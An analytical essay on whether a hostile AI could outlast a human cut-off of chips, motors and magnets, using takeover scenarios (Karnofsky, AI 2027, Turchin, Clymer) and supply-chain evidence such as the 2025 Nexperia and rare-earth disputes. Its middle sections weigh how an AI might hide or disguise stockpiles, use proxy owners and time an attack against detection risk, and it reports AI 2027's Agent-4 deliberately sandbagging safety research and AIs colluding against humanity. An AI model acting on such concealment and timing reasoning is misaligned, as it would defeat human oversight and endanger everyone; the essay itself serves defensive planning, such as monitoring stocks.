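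Binder disagrees with people who think jobs that resist automation will hold back growth. If people still have to do one task in twenty, he argues, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers, because the people who did the other nineteen tasks can move to the remaining one. He thinks AI will probably be able to do that task too by then. This is a good answer for an economy whose people want it to grow. In a cut, people would refuse to work, and production could stop because nobody was doing the twentieth task. Lee's mine in Chile is an example.

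The calculation also assumes that industries can be any size and work equally well. On that assumption, a thousandth of a steelworks would make a thousandth of the steel, so a thousandth of the American economy would grow as fast as the whole. Real plants are harder to shrink, so an AI that controlled a few factories would probably expand production more slowly than Binder's figures imply, and it might not be able to make everything it needed.

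An AI that survives the cut and builds its missing plants may still be too late to win. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. He has rival states in mind, but people could gain the same advantage over an AI. If both sides had automated industries growing at that rate, and a cut halted the AI's for two years, the ratio of its output to theirs would fall to a quarter of what it had been. Even if human industry didn't grow at all, an AI that started with a thousandth of it would need ten years of annual doubling to catch up, and people could attack its factories and power supply during that time.

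## The case that an AI would prepare first, and the reply that preparation would show

An AI that could foresee those lost years would have good reason to build up its supplies before anyone turned against it. Carmakers keep their stocks small because large ones cost money, and few plan for every supplier stopping at once. An AI that planned for this and controlled a factory's purchasing could order more and wait for it to arrive. If so, the days of supply that firms normally hold are a minimum, and a poor guide to what a hostile AI would hold.

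This argument applies only to an AI that has had hostile aims for some time and can influence what factories buy. An AI whose aims turned hostile last month, or that people caught early, would have only the supplies that purchasing staff had ordered for their own reasons.

### Karnofsky's AI headquarters

In the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate with each other. He thinks they would mostly behave themselves and wait, much as people who want a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Meanwhile, people would keep building more AI systems because it would be profitable.

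If the plan became obvious too early, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots and drones. Human allies could acquire the site, and because it would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it very hard to detect. He adds that people, some of them unaware of what they were doing, might help manufacture large numbers of robots with back doors that would let the AI take control.

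Karnofsky writes about money, property, factories and "resources", but he never mentions stocks of parts or asks where the factories would get motors and chips if suppliers refused to deliver. A headquarters could have its own assembly line and still depend on outside sensors as heavily as the invented robot factory does. His reasoning about patience also applies to parts, though he doesn't make that argument.

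His figures suggest that an AI would have enough labour to plan a reserve. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers used for training could then run copies for a combined 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year, which is more than 2,000 for each of Ford's 130,000 parts. But the copies couldn't look up information that small suppliers had never recorded, and some suppliers might wonder why a customer was asking about their chemicals and bearings.

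*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively objects that his story leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of real events. Geopolitics could hinder or help an AI trying to build a stockpile. Governments that compete over chips may already be watching who buys them, but a government that wants its own robot industry might pay for the stockpile.

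### The factories in *AI 2027*

In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), governments help the AI in this way. Late in 2027, Agent-5, an AI built by a fictional American company, could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It decides to wait. According to a note to the scenario, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. It loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, whereas a rash move might let people stop it for good, since they still have nuclear weapons and more physical power.

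In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where factories can ignore most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere take highly paid work in the zones, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. A successor that serves both Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then "waits unusually long" before it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

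The extra time would help the AI a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, and faster while it could trade with people. If production doubled every year from a million robots a month, the factories would make about 32 million more in the next eighteen months.

Waiting also makes the AI less dependent on outside supplies. The notes to *AI 2027* say that the young robot economy relies on shipments from the human economy and on human mines, so cutting off supplies in 2028 might have done serious damage. By the time the robot economy is as large as the human one, its factories have made huge quantities of mining robots and solar panels for future demand. This stock of equipment, rather than parts, is the closest the scenario comes to describing a reserve. The scenario gives no figure for how long any stock would last.

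Cotra cites *AI 2027* as an example of an AI that works towards self-sufficiency in secret. The manipulation in the scenario is secret, but investors, workers and two governments know where the factories are and what they produce. Cotra also suggests that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps. In *AI 2027*, people see the steps but mistake them for economic growth.

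### Turchin's objection

Alexey Turchin, who posts on LessWrong as avturchin, is less sure that people would leave the factories alone. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023), he writes that a conventional robotic infrastructure "will be visible and attacked before completion".

Yudkowsky's scenarios rely on nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves. In *AGI Ruin*, he holds that a sufficiently powerful AI could easily become independent of human infrastructure, and his usual example starts with the AI emailing some DNA sequences. Turchin estimates that making the DNA would take a few weeks and the first round of copying a few days, with nothing for people to notice until the final strike. Ordinary robots need factories and power supplies, which are harder to hide and take longer to build.

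Turchin doesn't conclude that an AI limited to ordinary robots would fail. The rest of his post describes one that takes over a country through human puppets and has robots build more robots there for about a year. He sees chip plants as the main difficulty. He says the work should be "initially invisible" and would probably move underground, where it couldn't use sunlight for energy. He admits that it could be difficult to hide, because the infrastructure would have to grow until it was comparable in size to the whole world economy.

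It needs to be that large because the AI in his scenario intends to live without people. Outlasting a cut for a year or two takes much less. The invented factory needed 1.1 million sensors while it built a sensor plant. If each weighed 50 grams, together they would weigh 55 tonnes and might fit in three shipping containers. Satellite images wouldn't reveal a stockpile that small, but the sensor maker's sales staff would probably notice the order.

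One reader of Turchin's post replied that the AI would not need secrecy. If it could develop something like a data centre maintained by robots, companies would willingly buy and sell it and help with whatever the AI couldn't yet do. The robot sector would grow rich enough to outbid everyone else for security, lobbying and influence over the media. When it came to taking people's land, the process might look more like the enclosures in early modern England, when landlords pushed villagers off the commons, than like a war. Another participant agreed that the infrastructure would have to look peaceful, and suggested factory robots.

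Robots are already common enough to make this plausible. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict research, and two Chinese firms each sold more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A hostile AI that built a few thousand humanoids that year would have looked like another successful manufacturer.

Turchin's argument works only if people would both see the factories and attack them. The reader accepts that people would see them but denies that they would attack. Karnofsky also suggests that a headquarters might acquire enough weapons and human allies to make people hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. People might agree to cut supplies sooner than to launch an air strike, but a cut could also become painful if they waited too long. A third participant argued that once robots ran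 every factory, using a kill switch might hurt people almost as much as the AI, and the same would be true of cutting off those factories' parts.

### Where an AI could keep its reserve

How much of the preparation people could see depends on who holds the stockpile and what reason they give for it. An AI could hide a stockpile completely, keep one openly for what seemed to be an ordinary business purpose, or rely on stockpiles owned by people and firms it influenced.

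In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines a large secret store. His fictional AI, U3, prepares hidden industrial bases before it attacks and runs them with human collaborators. Turchin's argument applies most strongly to preparations like these. Anyone who found a secret warehouse full of robot parts would know somebody was planning something, and the AI would have no innocent explanation ready. But officials couldn't seize a store that stayed hidden until supplies were cut.

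An open stock doesn't have this problem, because the AI only has to hide the stock's purpose. After the Nexperia dispute, a car company that ordered three months of basic chips would look prudent. Planned growth is an even better excuse. If a company says it will double its output and buys three months of parts at the new rate, those parts will last six months if it then leaves output unchanged. Cotra expects AI companies to take over parts of their own supply chain where suppliers are slow to automate, which would give them ordinary reasons to hold their suppliers' materials as well.

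The reader's reply to Turchin and the story in *AI 2027* both describe this kind of open preparation. But an open stock can only be so large. Simchi-Levi thought 60 weeks of cover was far more than companies need, and a finance director would probably question such a stock before any security agency did. Officials would also know where it was, so they could lock the warehouse on the day of the cut. The stock would prolong production only if the AI could defend it, move it in time or persuade officials to leave it alone.

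An AI could build up larger stocks without looking strange if others owned them. One participant in the discussion of Turchin's post described a secretive, AI-run hedge fund that buys companies and votes to hand more of their decisions to AI systems. Suppose ten such companies, each as large as the invented factory, held six extra weeks of sensors. Each would look cautious, but together they would hold enough to supply one factory for 60 weeks. Turchin's argument is weak here, because people could see every warehouse and still not realise that one AI controlled all the stocks. Karnofsky's point that the AI's property would officially be human property fits this case best.

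The AI would have less control over these stocks than over its own. After a cut, somebody would have to move the sensors to its factory against orders. Owners who knew about the plan might do it, but any of them could also report the plan. Owners who thought they were just following good business advice would have little reason to break the law. A reserve that depended on them might therefore be unavailable when the AI needed it.

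### What waiting costs

The longer an AI waits, the more it can store, but people also have more time to discover its plan, retrain it or replace it. Many arguments about AI takeover avoid this problem by assuming that takeover would be easy. According to a summary of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the AI faces more complex trade-offs without that assumption.

A simple model shows when waiting pays. Let *h* be the chance each month that discovery, retraining or replacement ends the plan, and let *P*(*T*) be the AI's chance of winning if it acts after *T* months. Its overall chance of success is

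*S*(*T*) = (1 − *h*)^*T* × *P*(*T*).

Suppose an AI would have a 40% chance of success if it acted now and a 70% chance after 24 months of building reserves. (These numbers are invented.) If *h* is 1%, it has a 79% chance of lasting the 24 months, so waiting raises its overall chance of success to about 55%. If *h* is 3%, it has a 48% chance of lasting that long, and waiting lowers its chance of success to about 34%. Acting now and waiting give the same chance when *h* is about 2.3%.

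The monthly risk also depends on how the AI prepares, and a secret store probably raises it more than an open one does. An AI that expects people to replace it next month gains almost nothing by waiting and might act with whatever is in the warehouse. Ordinary stock levels could then be a fair guide to its reserves, even if they badly understate those of a patient AI.

*AI 2027* shows how close a patient AI might come to failing. Agent-4, which goes on to design Agent-5, has to keep doing useful work because people would notice if it stopped and would train the behaviour away. But it deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to its replacement. An older model, Agent-3, catches it. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some safety research tasks, which suggests Agent-4 had been holding back. The safety team wants to bring back Agent-3, but a committee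 votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the scenario's other ending, people stay in control and build a system whose reasoning they can monitor.

Other AIs can also make waiting dangerous. Turchin points out that an AI that spent time building up one country would give rivals a chance to take over others. In *AI 2027* the Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but the two make a deal against humanity, which is partly why Agent-5 can wait safely.

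Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that a hostile AI would try to escape from its data centre, since people would eventually notice, but they list reasons why it might. It might be unable to make its successor share its goals. A company racing its competitors might respond to an escape with hasty retraining that didn't work. Copies outside the data centre could also move faster because they would no longer need human approval. If companies replaced their models often, the first reason would become more pressing, and a hostile AI might try to seize control sooner, with less time to build a reserve.

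## Chips: stocks held, time in production and time to build a plant

An AI that had to act before it could build a reserve would depend on the chips its factories and their suppliers already held. Robots and drones need several kinds. A processor does the heavy computing, such as working out from camera images where a robot should step. Microcontrollers, small and cheap computers on a single chip, run the joints and read their sensors. Transistors and diodes, the simplest parts, switch the current to the motors and protect the circuits. Data centres need the cheap parts for their power supplies and fans, as well as expensive processors.

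After a cut, a factory first uses its own stock of chips, which can last from a few days to several months. Chips already in production when the cut began may keep arriving for months. Building a plant to replace a lost one takes years.

### What chip users hold

In September 2021, during the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked chipmakers and their customers about supplies, and more than 150 firms responded. The median stock of the chips that buyers found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021, according to the department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. The department warned that if an overseas chip plant closed for two or three weeks, an American factory with three to five days of stock might have to close too.

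Those figures are five years old and describe an unusually bad shortage. They also leave out the chips that were easy to get, which a buyer might have had months of in stock. But a scarce chip is likely to be what limits production, so the scarce ones matter more here than the average. The U.S. Department of Commerce found the worst shortages among microcontrollers, analog chips (such as those that manage power) and the optoelectronic chips in sensors and switches. Many were made with older manufacturing processes. A robot factory needs the same kinds of chips.

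Carmakers increased their chip stocks after that shortage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025). On 4 October 2025, China blocked exports by Nexperia, which makes basic chips. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* reported that most parts suppliers had enough Nexperia chips to last until the end of October, or about four weeks, not counting distributors' stocks. Toyota began telling its suppliers to keep several months' supply of chips after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and still does, according to The Jerusalem Post. Julie Boote, an analyst quoted in the same article, had expected other carmakers to hold several months' supply too, because they said they would after the previous crisis.

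Stocks of basic chips may have fallen since. CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain* reports that Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that the company was "totally oversubscribed". He blamed competitors for moving capacity to more profitable products, and said AI data centres and robotics were taking up the remaining capacity. He gave no figures for customers' stocks. If those stocks are shrinking as they did before 2021, a cut in supply would stop production sooner now than it would have a year ago.

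### Chips already in production

A plant called a fab builds many copies of a circuit, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A second plant, often in another country, cuts the wafer into chips, puts each chip in a protective package with metal contacts, and tests it. The wafer takes roughly three months, and packaging and testing take roughly one more, though times vary a lot between chips.

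If people cut off only the fab's materials, a robot factory may not run short of chips for many months. The table applies the round numbers to the invented robot factory, which had 60 days of control chips in its warehouse and another 30 days in transit or at distributors. It assumes steady production at every stage.

| What people stop | Chips that still reach the factory | Control chips last |
|---|---|---|
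| All deliveries to the factory | None | 60 days |
| Finished chips leaving the packaging plant | Those in transit or at distributors | 90 days |
| Wafers leaving the fab | The same, plus those in packaging | 120 days |
| Materials entering the fab | The same, plus those on unfinished wafers | 210 days |

The last two rows matter only if someone is still willing to finish and deliver the chips. That could happen if the AI or a government friendly to it controlled the fab. People who controlled every stage would block delivery of the finished chips.

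### Building a new fab

TSMC is due to open a fab in Dresden in 2027, according to the German broadcaster DW. Work on the site began in August 2024, so the project will have taken about three years, even though TSMC has far more experience than most companies. After the fab opens, staff will still have to adjust the process until most of the chips work, and customers will have to test the chips before relying on them.

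The robot factory has 90 days of chips, so if it lost its chip supplier and had to wait three years for a new fab, it would be idle for about two years and nine months.

A fab also needs lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto the wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the most advanced ones. It builds them to order, and customers commonly wait more than a year. A company can order them while the fab is still being built, so this wait need not add to the three years. But ASML could refuse to sell to an AI whose supplies had been cut. The AI would then have to use machines it already had or learn to build its own, which might well take longer than building the fab.

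An AI would have more options for making microcontrollers and transistors, because older machines can make them, more than one company sells those machines, and there is a second-hand market. An AI that bought some of the machines before supplies were cut could have a good commercial excuse, because basic chips are currently in short supply. It would still need people or robots to run and service the machines.

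### Nexperia's two cuts

An AI might also try to get chips from an existing fab willing to make them. Nexperia and its customers have recently had to look for replacement suppliers in this way. The company is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and the Chinese firm Wingtech has owned it since 2018. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute about 70% of its finished products came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

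The main events of autumn 2025 were these:

- 30 September: The Dutch economics minister invokes the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used emergency law, over "serious governance shortcomings" at Nexperia. The minister can now block or reverse company decisions, although normal production can continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).
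- 4 October: China bans Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence, as Hazarika (2025), also of S&P Global Mobility, reports.
- 9 October: Nexperia warns customers that it can no longer fully guarantee supplies, according to the German car industry association VDA (2025).
- 12 October: The Dutch government announces its intervention publicly.
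- 27 and 28 October: Honda adjusts production in the United States and Canada, then stops its Mexican plant the next day, according to CBT News' *Honda to resume production as Nexperia chip shortage eases*.
- 29 October: Nexperia's head office tells customers it is stopping wafer deliveries to Dongguan. It says the Chinese business has refused to pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025).
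- Early November: After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in South Korea, China lets some exports resume. Nexperia describes this as a relaxation through exemptions, short of a full restoration. Honda hears that shipments have restarted, according to Macau Daily Times' *What to know about the crisis at chipmaker Nexperia*.
- 19 November: The Netherlands suspends its order after what the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities.

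Honda's Mexican plant stopped 24 days after the export ban because it lacked chips that sell for fractions of a penny each. A European-built car contains at least 2,000 simple chips like these, and S&P Global Mobility estimates that up to 600 of them could come from Nexperia.

### Why Honda stopped and GM did not

Honda was among the carmakers hit hardest. In November 2025 it made 53,646 vehicles in North America, 39% of its output a year earlier. Production there recovered quickly once chips arrived, and was 29% higher than a year earlier in December and 16% higher in January. If the previous year is a fair comparison, the extra output in those two months made up about 45,000 of the 84,000 vehicles missing in November. World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit* reports that Honda expected the shortage to cost it 150 billion yen, and that its executive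 vice president, Noriya Kaihara, said the company had relied on a single supplier for some parts.

The recovery didn't reach all of Honda's plants. The company extended its new-year stoppage at three plants in China by two weeks, to 19 January, but did not directly blame Nexperia, according to Reuters' *Honda extends China plants suspension on chip shortage* (2026).

Nissan had to cut production of its best-selling Rogue SUV. Its chief performance officer, Guillaume Cartier, knew people would say that Nissan had failed to learn from the last shortage. "But do you believe you will change all your supplies in three years?" he asked, according to The Jerusalem Post.

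Volkswagen's week of secure production in Germany ran only to 30 October (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). But Volkswagen had found another supplier that could make up for the lost chips, according to Autofile, a New Zealand trade publication. By 18 November, the head of the Volkswagen brand was saying that its chip supply was secure for now (More and Steitz, 2025).

General Motors lost no production, but it had to find alternative chips. According to Virginia Business, the shortage cost it $100 million in the last quarter of 2025 and was expected to cost another $100 million in the next. These are small sums for a company of GM's size. In *Toyota, suppliers weather Nexperia chip export halt with minimal disruption*, Chiang and Hsiao attribute GM's stability to its long practice of buying from several suppliers. They report that Tesla was also less affected than Honda, but give no figures for Tesla's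 chip stocks.

Toyota's suppliers had chips in stock and other sources to buy from. Denso, the largest of those Chiang and Hsiao mention, had expected the interruption and held plenty of chips. By the end of October it had also found other suppliers for 99% of the Nexperia chips it used. The remaining 1% needed design changes.

Bosch is much bigger than most robot makers and bought €200 million of Nexperia products a year, but The Jerusalem Post reports that it still didn't have enough alternatives ready and had to reduce working hours at factories. Someone at a European carmaker told the same reporters that the company didn't normally prepare second suppliers for Nexperia's chips because they were so cheap and easy to get.

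### Approving a substitute

Nexperia's cheap chips took a long time to replace when nobody had approved a substitute beforehand. Parts makers often solder them directly onto larger modules, and Hazarika explains that using a new chip means testing the electronic control unit again. For the German supplier Hella, approving alternatives could take up to a year, according to a person in the industry quoted by The Jerusalem Post. S&P Global Mobility thought it unlikely that any one company could replace Nexperia's whole range, so buyers had to look to different suppliers for diodes and logic chips.

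A hostile AI could probably approve substitute chips faster than carmakers do. Carmakers test thoroughly because a faulty brake or airbag can kill someone, and an AI might care less about failures. It couldn't skip testing, since chips that look identical on paper can behave differently in use. But a year is probably too long an estimate for an AI that had the right chips and only needed to test them.

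### Replacing wafers and packaging

The dispute had split Nexperia into two halves that each lacked a stage of production. The Chinese business had the plant in Dongguan but no longer received wafers from Europe. Without them, stocks in China could have run out by mid-December, six or seven weeks after deliveries stopped, according to an official cited in Tom's Hardware's *Europe's carmakers warn of chip shortage as Nexperia halts China-bound wafer shipments*.

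Nexperia's Chinese business expected to approve new domestic wafer suppliers in the first half of 2026, according to World Trade Scanner's *Nexperia China in Netherlands Seeks New Wafer Suppliers*. The process took somewhat longer. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the business began looking for suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, introduced a new type of wafer with Chinese partners at the end of March, and reached "risk production", an early stage before full production, in July and August. In September its head predicted that the three main product lines would have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

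That makes seven to ten months from the start of the search to early production, for some of the simplest chips made. The company had willing partners and already knew how to design and package the chips.

The European half had wafers but had lost most of its packaging. It moved work to other sites and began to add capacity. Nexperia's *Company message* (2026), published in May, said the European half was supplying many products as usual but expected deliveries of others to return to normal only gradually over the year. So seven months after the export ban, it had still not fully replaced the lost packaging, even though it had enough wafers and a large customer base to keep.

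An AI with excellent engineers might do this faster by designing the new process and planning the tests in much less time, but wafers would still take months to go through the fab. Finding a fab willing to help could be the slowest step. If the AI couldn't find one, it would have to build its own.

### How much a wider cut would change

Most of the car industry kept going during the 2025 Nexperia dispute, but this is weak evidence that cutting off chips doesn't work well, because the ban covered only one supplier with plenty of competitors. Hazarika puts Nexperia's share of the market for simple automotive chips at about 5% by revenue, although its share by number of chips is much higher, and other manufacturers sell equivalents. A cut aimed at an AI would have to include those manufacturers too. Under such a cut, GM could not have turned to its second suppliers and would have had to rely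 on its stock.

China also relaxed the ban after about five weeks. Four large suppliers, Bosch, Aumovio, ZF and Hella, were days away from stopping some production when exports resumed, according to a person quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Many of the carmakers that kept producing through October might have stopped in November or December. We can therefore learn a good deal from the dispute about the weakest companies, but not much about how long the others could have lasted.

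The same article reports that Jabil, a supplier to Apple, and the Austrian firm Melecs got around the ban by obtaining chips through Chinese entities that could pay in yuan. A hostile AI would look for similar gaps, and it would have an easy way to get chips if a cut left domestic sales open.

### What robot makers hold

The figure of four weeks comes from car suppliers, and robot makers might hold much more or much less. Order size alone could make a big difference, because suppliers commonly sell small transistors on reels of 3,000. For a firm that makes 5,000 robots a year, one reel would last about seven months if each robot used one such transistor, but about two days if each used 100.

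Company accounts don't show how long a manufacturer's chips would last, because they give the value of all stock together. A robot maker with six months of expensive processors and one week of cheap microcontrollers would appear to have plenty. To work out how long it could keep building robots, an analyst would need to know how many days its stock of each chip would last, including stock held by its distributors and the firms that assemble its circuit boards. The analyst would also need to know which substitutes the company has already tested and which plants make and package them, since two brands of chip might come from the same packaging plant.

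Taking robots apart would help identify their chips. S&P Global Mobility reviewed recent teardowns of about 100 vehicles, but it warns that many Nexperia parts are so small that a typical teardown would miss them. The stock figures have to come from the companies. A government could repeat the 2021 survey with robot makers and ask about every chip on the parts list, not only the scarce ones. It could do this every few months, since stocks can fall from weeks to days between surveys. Even an audit of one large manufacturer would show whether four weeks is a sensible guess.

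## Motors, magnets and gears

Besides chips, a humanoid robot needs actuators to move its arms and legs. The actuator at each joint combines a motor, a gearbox and a sensor. Actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Some of those parts come mainly from a few firms or a single country.

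### Inside the joint

An electric motor turns because the current in its windings creates a magnetic field that pushes against a second field. In most robot joints, the second field comes from permanent magnets that contain neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate from each other. Magnet makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to help the magnets keep their strength in a hot motor.

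A small motor spins fast but has little torque, or turning force, so designers put a reducer between the motor and the joint. A reducer is a compact, very precise gearbox that trades speed for torque. Ignoring friction, a 100:1 reducer on a motor that gives 0.5 newton-metres at 3,000 revolutions a minute would turn the joint at 30 revolutions a minute with 50 newton-metres, just enough to hold up ten kilograms at the end of a half-metre arm.

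humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 for arms but only 5:1 to 10:1 for legs, where a stiffer gearbox would cope badly with shocks from the ground.

The sensor in the joint is called an encoder. It is the part that ran out first in the invented robot factory.

### Where the parts come from

Motors are the easiest of these parts to find. Makers of electric cars, factory machines and consumer electronics already use similar ones in huge numbers, so McKinsey sees little risk of a shortage. It puts encoders at medium risk, because they are widely available but some aren't fast or stable enough for a robot that has to balance on two legs. The parts it rates as high risk include magnets, strain-wave gears (the compact reducers common in arms) and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line.

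Japanese firms have long led the market for precision gears. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the US government that one of them, Harmonic Drive Systems, controls 80% of the market for the type it makes. That share may be falling. The newsletter thebodyproblem reports that the Chinese firm Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's market since 2018 and may have overtaken Harmonic Drive there.

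China's lead in magnets is much larger. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), it makes 94% of sintered magnets, the strong kind used in cars and industrial motors, up from about half two decades ago. The IEA also reports that China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them. Japan is the second-largest magnet producer, but the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* estimates that Japan relies on China for about 70% of its rare-earth supply chain.

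China could therefore stop most magnet deliveries on its own. At least Japan and China would have to act together to cut off strain-wave gears.

### How many robots the parts would allow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, works out how many robots today's suppliers could support. It estimates that in 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) and 16 million drones. At 100 humanoids a day, the invented factory would make 36,500 a year, more than twice the world's humanoid output in 2025.

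For each part, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production by the number that one robot needs. Factories make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study has six of them in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. The limit is therefore

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in robot elbows, also limit production to 500,000 robots a year, because factories make 2 million reducers a year and each robot needs four. Supplies of the other parts would allow more robots.

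| Part | Humanoids a year if all supply went to them | Multiple of 2025 humanoid output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 31 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 |
| Strain-wave gears | 1,000,000 | 63 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 78 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 94 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 284 |

The real limits are lower, because other buyers would also want these parts, including the makers of half a million robotic arms a year. Public data on the parts are scarce, though, and Denain and Rivière think they have probably underestimated the supply of motors, screws and encoders. The limits also depend on the robot's design. The humanoid in the study has simple hands, whereas Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey. Denain and Rivière say the number of reducers per robot could triple or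 more if much of the industry built hands that complex.

McKinsey considers strain-wave gears a worse bottleneck than cycloidal ones, the reverse of the order in the table. Denain and Rivière count what factories make today, while McKinsey judges how hard it would be to make more. An AI cut off from its suppliers would have to make its own gears, so McKinsey's ranking is probably more relevant in that case.

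The limits in the table apply only while suppliers are willing to sell. A large supplier that stopped selling would be hard to replace, because the invented factory would need 219,000 planetary reducers a year, about 7% of world production, and few other firms could supply that many at short notice.

It also makes the build-up in *AI 2027* look difficult. If the scenario's million robots a month were humanoids like the one in the Epoch AI study, the factories would need 24 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now.

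### How long new capacity takes

Reducer makers could expand quite quickly, because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres of chipmaking and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a huge surge in demand could raise it ten- to thirtyfold. McKinsey is more cautious about strain-wave gears, because new production lines need special tools and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve the product.

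Robot factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months for a new one in China if money is no object, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries, a new plant takes more than two years, but American firms can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

If the hypothetical robot factory, which has 45 days of motors, lost its motor supplier and the AI took nine months to build a motor plant, the factory would stand idle for about seven and a half months. If the plant took two years, the factory would stand idle for more than 22 months. These building times may be too short, since they come from assembly plants and the AI would also have to find magnets.

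To estimate how fast output could grow, Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They also looked at earlier surges. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

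Some of their other cases fall outside that range. The war in Ukraine raised growth in the production of small attack drones only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year. American synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years.

All these forecasts assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière don't model robots that build robots or a superintelligent AI in charge. Either could speed up expansion, but a supply cut would slow it. They estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run. A hostile AI might struggle to find that many people willing to help.

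Magnets would probably take longer to replace than gears, because one plant has to separate the rare earths into individual oxides and others have to turn the oxides into metals, alloy powder and finished magnets. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* notes that only a handful of firms outside China supply key processing equipment, often at much higher prices and with long lead times. Taiwan's government is backing a pilot production line that could meet about half the island's rare-earth demand within three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*.

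Other countries have made some progress in refining. China's share of refining capacity fell from more than 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the trade outlet OGN, citing the IEA's latest outlook. Other countries are further behind on magnet plants, and those now planned could use only about a third of the expected mine output by 2035.

### The magnet shortage of 2025

In spring 2025, Chinese export controls gave factories abroad a taste of a magnet cut. The main events were these:

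- 4 April: China starts to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. It is retaliating against American tariffs.
- April: Chinese magnet exports fall 51% from March, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Global automotive industry faces critical bottlenecks as China tightens grip*. Shipments to the United States fall 58%, and those to India 78%.
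- 22 April: Elon Musk tells investors that the controls have affected production of Optimus.
- May: Exports fall by about half again, the South China Morning Post reports. Ford's Explorer plant in Chicago stands idle for a week.
- Early June: The European parts makers' association CLEPA says the controls have shut several production lines and plants, and that China has approved only about a quarter of licence applications. Suzuki says it has stopped making certain models, according to Fortune's *How China's embrace of rare earth export controls* (2025).
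- June: Exports recover to 3,188 tonnes from 1,238 in May, but are still 38% lower than a year earlier, as Lv and Howe (2025), in *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June*, report.
- July: Exports reach 5,577 tonnes, 5.7% more than a year earlier, according to Creamer Media's *China's rare earth magnet exports hit six-month high in July*.

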